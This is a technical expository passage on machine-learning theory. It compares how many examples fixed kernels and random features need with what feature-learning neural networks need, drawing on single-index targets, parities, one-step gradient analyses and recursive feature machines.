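Suppose f_1, …, f_N are orthonormal functions and the kernel treats them all alike, because some symmetry of the data and the kernel turns each into the others. Their learnabilities are then equal and sum to at most n, so each is at most n/N. The error bound that Simon and colleagues used for parity, (1 − L)² for a target of mean square 1 and learnability L, then gives, for n ≤ N,

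test error ≥ (1 − n/N)²

It therefore takes at least N/2 examples to reduce the error to a quarter of what predicting zero would give. If a kernel favours some of the N functions, at least one still has a learnability of at most n/N.

The argument works because kernel regression multiplies the labels by a matrix that doesn't depend on them. Its bound doesn't apply to a trained network, whose features depend on the labels.

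### A function of one hidden direction

The standard example is a single-index target, f⋆(x) = g(u·x), where u is an unknown unit vector in d dimensions. Let the inputs be uniform on a sphere of radius √d, and let f⋆ be a spherical harmonic of degree ℓ. When d is large, g is then close to the Hermite polynomial H_ℓ. There is one such target for every direction u. They aren't orthogonal to each other, but together they span all the harmonics of degree ℓ, and their average learnability equals the average over an orthonormal basis of those harmonics. A rotation-invariant kernel has the same learnability for every u, so the bound holds with N equal to the number of harmonics:

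N = ((2ℓ + d − 2)/ℓ) · C(d + ℓ − 3, ℓ − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For d = 100 and ℓ = 3, this is (104/3) × 4,950 = 171,600. Every rotation-invariant kernel, including the tangent kernel of a fully connected network of any depth, therefore needs at least 85,800 examples to reduce the error to a quarter, and about 154,000 to reduce it to 1%. With frozen random features the learnabilities sum to at most the smaller of n and k, so the network also needs at least 85,800 neurons.

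For large d, this agrees with the roughly d^ℓ growth that Mei and colleagues proved for the number of samples and neurons needed. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019) adds that, with unlimited data, tangent features can fit polynomials one degree higher than random features can at the same width, because each neuron supplies d tangent features.

The kernel needs enough examples to fit all 171,600 harmonics, although 99 free numbers for u and a function of one variable fully describe the target.

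### How a network finds the direction

A single neuron h(w·x), with w of length 1, has overlap m = w·u with the hidden direction u. Expanding the neuron and the target in Hermite polynomials gives their correlation as a sum of terms proportional to m^j, one for each degree j that both contain. If the lowest non-constant degree in g is p, known as the information exponent, the pull towards u is proportional to m^(p−1) when m is small. A random w has an overlap of about 1/√d, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions. In that case, the pull is at full strength from the start for a target with a linear part (p = 1), but about 100 times weaker for H_3 (p = 3).

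Noise counteracts the pull. If each step uses one new example and has size η, the noise in the other d − 1 directions lengthens w, and rescaling w to length 1 shrinks m by a fraction of order η²d. The pull exceeds this shrinkage only if η is below about m^(p−2)/d. With η near that limit, the first doubling of m takes about d·m^(−2(p−2)) steps, which is d^(p−1) at m = 1/√d. For p above 2, this heuristic estimate agrees with the rate that Gérard Ben Arous and colleagues proved in 2021.

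This rate is specific to the training method, and *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) lists methods that learn the same target from less data. Smoothing the loss lowers the requirement to d^(p/2), which is optimal for methods that use the labels only through their correlations with functions of the input. Using each example twice makes the requirement linear in d, up to logarithmic factors, for any polynomial g, if the learning rates are chosen well. By the second pass, the first update has shifted the neuron's input on example i by an amount that depends on y_i, so the new gradient contains nonlinear functions of the label.

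Nonlinear functions of the label help because they can have lower-degree components than the label itself. If x is Gaussian and y = H_3(u·x), then y is uncorrelated with every linear function of x, but sign(y) is correlated with u·x. The average of sign(y)·(u·x) is 2(2φ(√3) − φ(0)) ≈ −0.44, where φ is the Gaussian density. The average of sign(y_i)x_i over the training set is therefore about −0.44u plus noise of length about √(d/n). Taking w to be the unit vector in the direction of this average and fitting a multiple of H_3(w·x) gives an error of 1 − m⁶, where m = |w·u|. Reducing the error to a quarter requires m = 0.953, which takes about 5,000 examples in 100 dimensions.

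| Method, for the target H_3(u·x) | Growth | d = 100 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rotation-invariant kernel, error of 1/4 | d³ | at least 85,800 | at least 84 million |
| One pass of gradient descent | d² | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Smoothed gradient descent | d^1.5 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| Signs of the labels, error of 1/4 | d | 5,000 | 51,000 |

The two rows for gradient descent leave out constants and logarithms, so only their growth is comparable with the rest.

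The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that for polynomials it is 2 if g is even and 1 otherwise, so for every polynomial the number of examples can grow about linearly in d. Targets with a generative exponent above 2 stay out of reach with order d examples, but *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) describes them as extremely fine-tuned. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) extends the roughly linear growth to targets that depend on several hidden directions. An earlier analysis of network training needed about d² examples for these targets.

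### Approximating a single neuron

Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, studied how well frozen features can represent a single ReLU neuron max(0, w⋆·x + b⋆) with Gaussian inputs. They began with the simpler case of a linear target w⋆·x, where w⋆ has length 1, and random linear features w_j·x. The k features span a random k-dimensional subspace that is independent of w⋆, so if k is at most half the input dimension d, the squared error is almost certainly at least 1/4.

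For the ReLU neuron, they first build a wave. A sum of about 6d² ReLUs of w·x, with regularly spaced bends, rises and falls like a sine. If w has length d and a random direction, such a wave has an exponentially small correlation with any fixed function. A combination of k fixed features with moderate weights is therefore nearly uncorrelated with most of these waves and can't approximate them. But each wave is a sum of ReLU neurons, so if the features could approximate every neuron precisely enough, they could approximate the wave as well. At least one neuron must be out of reach. The theorem says that for some bias b⋆ of size at most about 6d⁴, and any w⋆ of length d³, a squared error of 1/50 requires

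k · max_j |a_j| ≥ exp(cd)/(200d⁴)

with c a constant. Either the number of features or their output weights a_j must be exponentially large. This version covers any features that start with a random linear map of the input, including deep random networks. A second version covers arbitrary fixed features, including the functions K(x, x_i) of a kernel method, but guarantees only that some w⋆ is hard. Yehudai and Shamir conjecture that the condition on the output weights is unnecessary.

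However, the required accuracy is extreme. Without a bias, a neuron with weights of length d³ has a mean square output of d⁶/2, so at d = 100 an error of 1/50 is less than one part in 10¹³ of it. Rough approximation takes far fewer examples. On the sphere, a ReLU neuron without bias has about 98% of its mean square in degrees 0, 1 and 2, so a kernel with n well above d² learns all but about 2% of it. Learning more takes around d⁴ examples for the degree-4 part and d⁶ for the degree-6 part. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) reports that with any number of examples polynomial in d, the kernel's error stays above some positive constant, while one trainable neuron learns the target from about d log d examples, or about 460 when d = 100.

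### When the inputs share the target's structure

All of this assumes inputs that spread evenly over d dimensions. Ghorbani and colleagues relaxed that assumption to explain why kernels nevertheless do well on images. In their model, the target depends only on d_0 of the d directions, and the inputs have variance r² along those directions and 1 along the others. The number of examples that a rotation-invariant kernel needs for a degree-ℓ component is then about (d_eff)^ℓ, with

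d_eff = max(d_0, d/r²)

This happens because, as in the product rule for eigenvalues, raising the variance of a direction raises the eigenvalue of every polynomial in it. The table uses the dimensions from the simulations, d = 1,024 and d_0 = 16, and leaves out constants.

| Variance r² of the relevant directions | d_eff | Examples for degree 2 | Examples for degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1 million | 1.1 billion |
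| 8 | 128 | 16,000 | 2.1 million |
| 64 | 16 | 256 | 4,100 |

In the last row, the kernel does as well as it would if the 16 relevant directions were known in advance. For networks, Ghorbani and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error of the best network of a given width, and this bound depends on d_0 but not on r². The theorem does not show that training finds such a network. In their simulations, trained networks had much lower error than the tangent kernel. The networks' error also rose as r² shrank, though less sharply than the kernel's, and Ghorbani and colleagues did not explain why.

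Images fit the favourable case because their low spatial frequencies have most of the variance and most of the information about the label. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this explanation by altering the images. On the original Fashion-MNIST images (small pictures of clothes), a two-layer network, its random feature and tangent models, and the corresponding kernels all had similar accuracy. When they added noise to the high frequencies of both training and test images, which spreads the variance more evenly, the fixed-feature models lost accuracy quickly and the network lost much less. In a second test, they replaced the low frequencies with Gaussian noise of the same covariance, so that only the weaker high frequencies contained information about the label. The kernels' accuracy again fell much faster than the networks' accuracy, both on Fashion-MNIST and with convolutional models on CIFAR-10.

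### Parities and arbitrary input distributions

The counting argument is especially simple for inputs made of bits, each +1 or −1. A target that is the product of three hidden coordinates out of 100 could be any of 161,700 orthonormal functions. If the kernel treats the coordinates alike, each of these functions has learnability at most n/161,700. Counting gives no useful bound for the full parity, which is the product of all d coordinates, because there is only one such function. Simon and colleagues therefore also needed the ordering of the eigenvalues for their bound.

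Theorists have proved that networks learn parities of a few hidden bits faster than fixed features can. For parities of many hidden bits, researchers strongly believe that standard networks trained by gradient descent fail about as badly as fixed features do, even though Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving linear equations, easily finds the hidden bits when the labels have no noise.

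Until 2026, every proof that learned features are computationally better assumed a particular input distribution. This left open whether the advantage came from convenient inputs. Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, removed the assumption, answering a question that Feldman and colleagues had posed earlier that year. The input consists of m blocks of m² bits. Each block has a hidden conjunction, a list of bits that must be on and bits that must be off, and the label is +1 if at least one block satisfies its conjunction. Fixed features whose weighted sums have the right sign for every such target on every input must number at least 2^(cm), for some constant c. A two-layer ReLU network learns the same targets to any chosen error ε, under every input distribution, in time at most

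exp(O(m^(2/3) log²(m/ε)))

Training takes one step on the hidden weights, using only the sign of each gradient entry, and then fits the output weights. During the first step, Barzilai adds random noise to the biases so that some neurons happen to be active on just a few positive examples. Each bit has two weights, one for the condition "on" and one for "off". The step adds 1 to the weight of every condition that holds in at least one of those examples and leaves the other weights unchanged. On a new input, the neuron then computes a constant minus the number of conditions that hold now but held in none of the selected examples. If the selected examples all satisfied the block's conjunction, this number includes every violation of the conjunction. Weighted sums of such neurons can approximate the conjunction, but weighted sums of a few features chosen in advance cannot.

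The separation is real but appears only for very large inputs. If we ignore ε and set all the unspecified constants to 1, the network's time bound falls below 2^m only at around m = 10⁸, with 10²⁴ input bits. The comparison also slightly favours the network, because the fixed features must represent every target exactly while the network may make errors.

### What one gradient step does to the features

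For ordinary two-layer networks, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, worked out how features start to change. They took one gradient step on the hidden weights and then ran ridge regression on the new features with fresh data. The inputs are Gaussian, the target is g(u·x) with a non-zero linear part, and n, k and d grow in proportion. They proved that the change in the weights is nearly a matrix of rank one:

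Δw_j ≈ ημ a_j b, with b = (1/n) Σ_i y_i x_i

Here μ is the average of z·h(z) over a standard Gaussian z. Every neuron moves along the same vector b, in proportion to its output weight. With enough data, b points along u, because the average of y·x is a multiple of u. In the feature matrix, the entry h(w_j·x_i) becomes h(w_j·x_i + ημa_j b·x_i), so every column now depends on the same projection b·x.

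We can redo the eigenfunction analysis on these new features. The w_j and a_j are independent Gaussians, so the new weights w_j + ημa_j b are also Gaussian, with extra variance along b. At large width, the new kernel is therefore the old kernel applied to stretched inputs:

K_1(x, x') = K(Mx, Mx')

where M multiplies the component along b by some factor r and leaves the rest alone. This puts the network in the situation that Ghorbani and colleagues studied, with the variance in the relevant direction raised from 1 to r². For a moderate stretch, the product rule multiplies the eigenvalue of a degree-ℓ polynomial in b·x by r^(2ℓ). With r² = 10, the cubic's eigenvalue rises a thousandfold, and d_eff falls from 100 to 10.

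The size of r depends on the learning rate η. In Ba and colleagues' scaling, r² stays bounded if η does, so d_eff is still proportional to d, and order d examples should be enough only for the linear part of the target. Consistent with this, they prove that after a small step, ridge regression does better than with the initial features but can't beat the best linear function of the input. If η is of order √k, then r² is of order d, and nonlinear parts can be learned too.

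When the activation and the target are both the S-shaped error function erf, about 91% of the target's mean square is linear, and with n proportional to d no rotation-invariant kernel can learn the other 9%. After one large gradient step, the error falls in proportion to d/n. But Ba and colleagues showed such an advantage only for certain pairs of activation and target. The step also depends on the target's linear part, so for H_3(u·x) the vector b is pure noise.

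### Kernels that learn

If training mostly stretches the inputs along useful directions, a kernel method could do the stretching itself. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Feature learning in neural networks and kernel machines that recursively learn features*, built such a method, the recursive feature machine. It uses a Laplace kernel with an adjustable distance,

K_M(x, x') = exp(−‖x − x'‖_M / s), with ‖z‖²_M = zᵀMz

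where the matrix M starts as the identity. The method then repeats two steps:

1. Fit kernel regression with the current M, giving a function f.
2. Replace M with the average over training inputs of ∇f(x_i)∇f(x_i)ᵀ.

For a single-index target the true gradient is g'(u·x)u, so with a perfect fit M would be proportional to uuᵀ. The distance between two inputs would then depend only on u·x, making the regression one-dimensional instead of d-dimensional. In practice, the first fit has to capture some dependence on u·x for later rounds to amplify.

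Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that the gradient matrix closely resembles W_1ᵀW_1, where W_1 holds the first-layer weights of a trained fully connected network. On tasks such as detecting glasses in photographs of faces, the leading eigenvectors of the two matrices had a correlation above 0.99. They also compared test accuracy on SVHN house numbers, where the label is the middle digit and neighbouring digits are distractions. A Laplace kernel reached 74.7%, a tangent kernel 79.4%, a fully connected network 84.4%, and a tangent kernel on the recursively learned features 84.7%. The method adapts one matrix acting on the raw input, so these results are evidence about fully connected networks and not about deeper stages of processing.

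*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* by Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) extends the idea to many layers. If z(x) is the current representation, the method forms

C = (1/n) Σ_i y_i z(x_i) z(x_i)ᵀ

keeps the eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues, projects onto them, and passes the result through random neurons to get the next representation. For y = H_2(u·x), the average of C over the data is √2·uuᵀ, so its leading eigenvector is u. Each layer thus has its own kernel, chosen with the help of the labels. A new feature becomes learnable when its correlation with the label rises above the sampling noise, whose size depends on the effective dimension of the current kernel.

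Depth helps when a target can be built up in simple steps. A quadratic function of one hidden quadratic feature has degree 4 in the input, so in 100 dimensions a fixed kernel needs millions of examples to learn it. Once a layer has found the feature, the network only has to learn a degree-2 function of one variable. But the first layer can only find the feature if it correlates with the label. Dandi and colleagues derived a procedure for learning in these steps from gradient descent with very small starting weights, each layer's much smaller than those of the layer before. When data and training steps were scarce, the procedure had a lower error on CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles than training the network layer by layer with gradient descent.

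### Where fixed kernels match or beat feature learners

For some targets, no method can improve on a fixed kernel. If the target is a random draw from a Gaussian process with covariance K, and the labels have Gaussian noise of variance δ, then kernel ridge regression with kernel K computes the posterior mean that Williams used. The posterior mean has the lowest average squared error of any method, including trained networks, because such a target has no hidden direction for them to find.

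Feature learning can also fail to help when the target does have a direction. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, took one gradient step in an infinitely wide network with h(t) = t. Layer ℓ's kernel matrix changes from K to

K + η² · [ℓ(ℓ+1)(2ℓ+1)/6] · K y yᵀ K / n²

so the new part is aligned with the labels and is 14 times larger in the third layer than in the first. Ridge regression with the new kernel gives the old prediction multiplied by a constant of at least 1. This undoes some of the ridge's shrinkage but also amplifies noise. With inputs that vary equally in all directions, they proved that no step size beats a well-tuned ridge on the original kernel. An advantage appears when the inputs have one direction of extra variance that is aligned with the target. For n = d/5 and a direction with 11 times the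 usual variance, the theorem guarantees an advantage when the squared alignment divided by the noise variance is between about 0.13 and 0.48. Linear networks can only learn linear functions, for which a rotation-invariant kernel already needs no more than order d examples.

A third case comes from models that receive a new task as a list of examples in their input and must solve it without changing their weights. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compared two small attention models on such tasks, one with fixed nonlinear features and one with a learned nonlinear output. The fixed-feature model needed order d^ℓ examples in its input to learn the degree-ℓ part of the target, while the learned-output model needed order d to learn all degrees at once. But on tasks that had already appeared in training, the fixed-feature model could have lower error if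 there were few distinct tasks and plenty of training data, because its much larger feature space gives it more room to memorise.

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, studied a task in which some training labels follow a rule and the rest are random facts that the model must recall. On a version built from CIFAR-10, fixed kernels faced a trade-off between generalising and memorising, and features learned by deeper networks greatly reduced it.

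The separation theorems are least informative about natural data. They place u among directions of equal variance, whereas in photographs the directions that matter for the label also tend to vary most, and the measured gaps on images are far smaller than the ratio of d³ to d. The lower bounds for rotation-invariant kernels also don't apply to convolutional kernels, whose design reflects some of the structure of images. Barzilai's theorem holds for every distribution of bits, but only for specially constructed labels. The experiments with altered image frequencies come closest to testing the mechanism on real images, but the large gap appeared only after Ghorbani and colleagues removed the structure that the kernels relied on.
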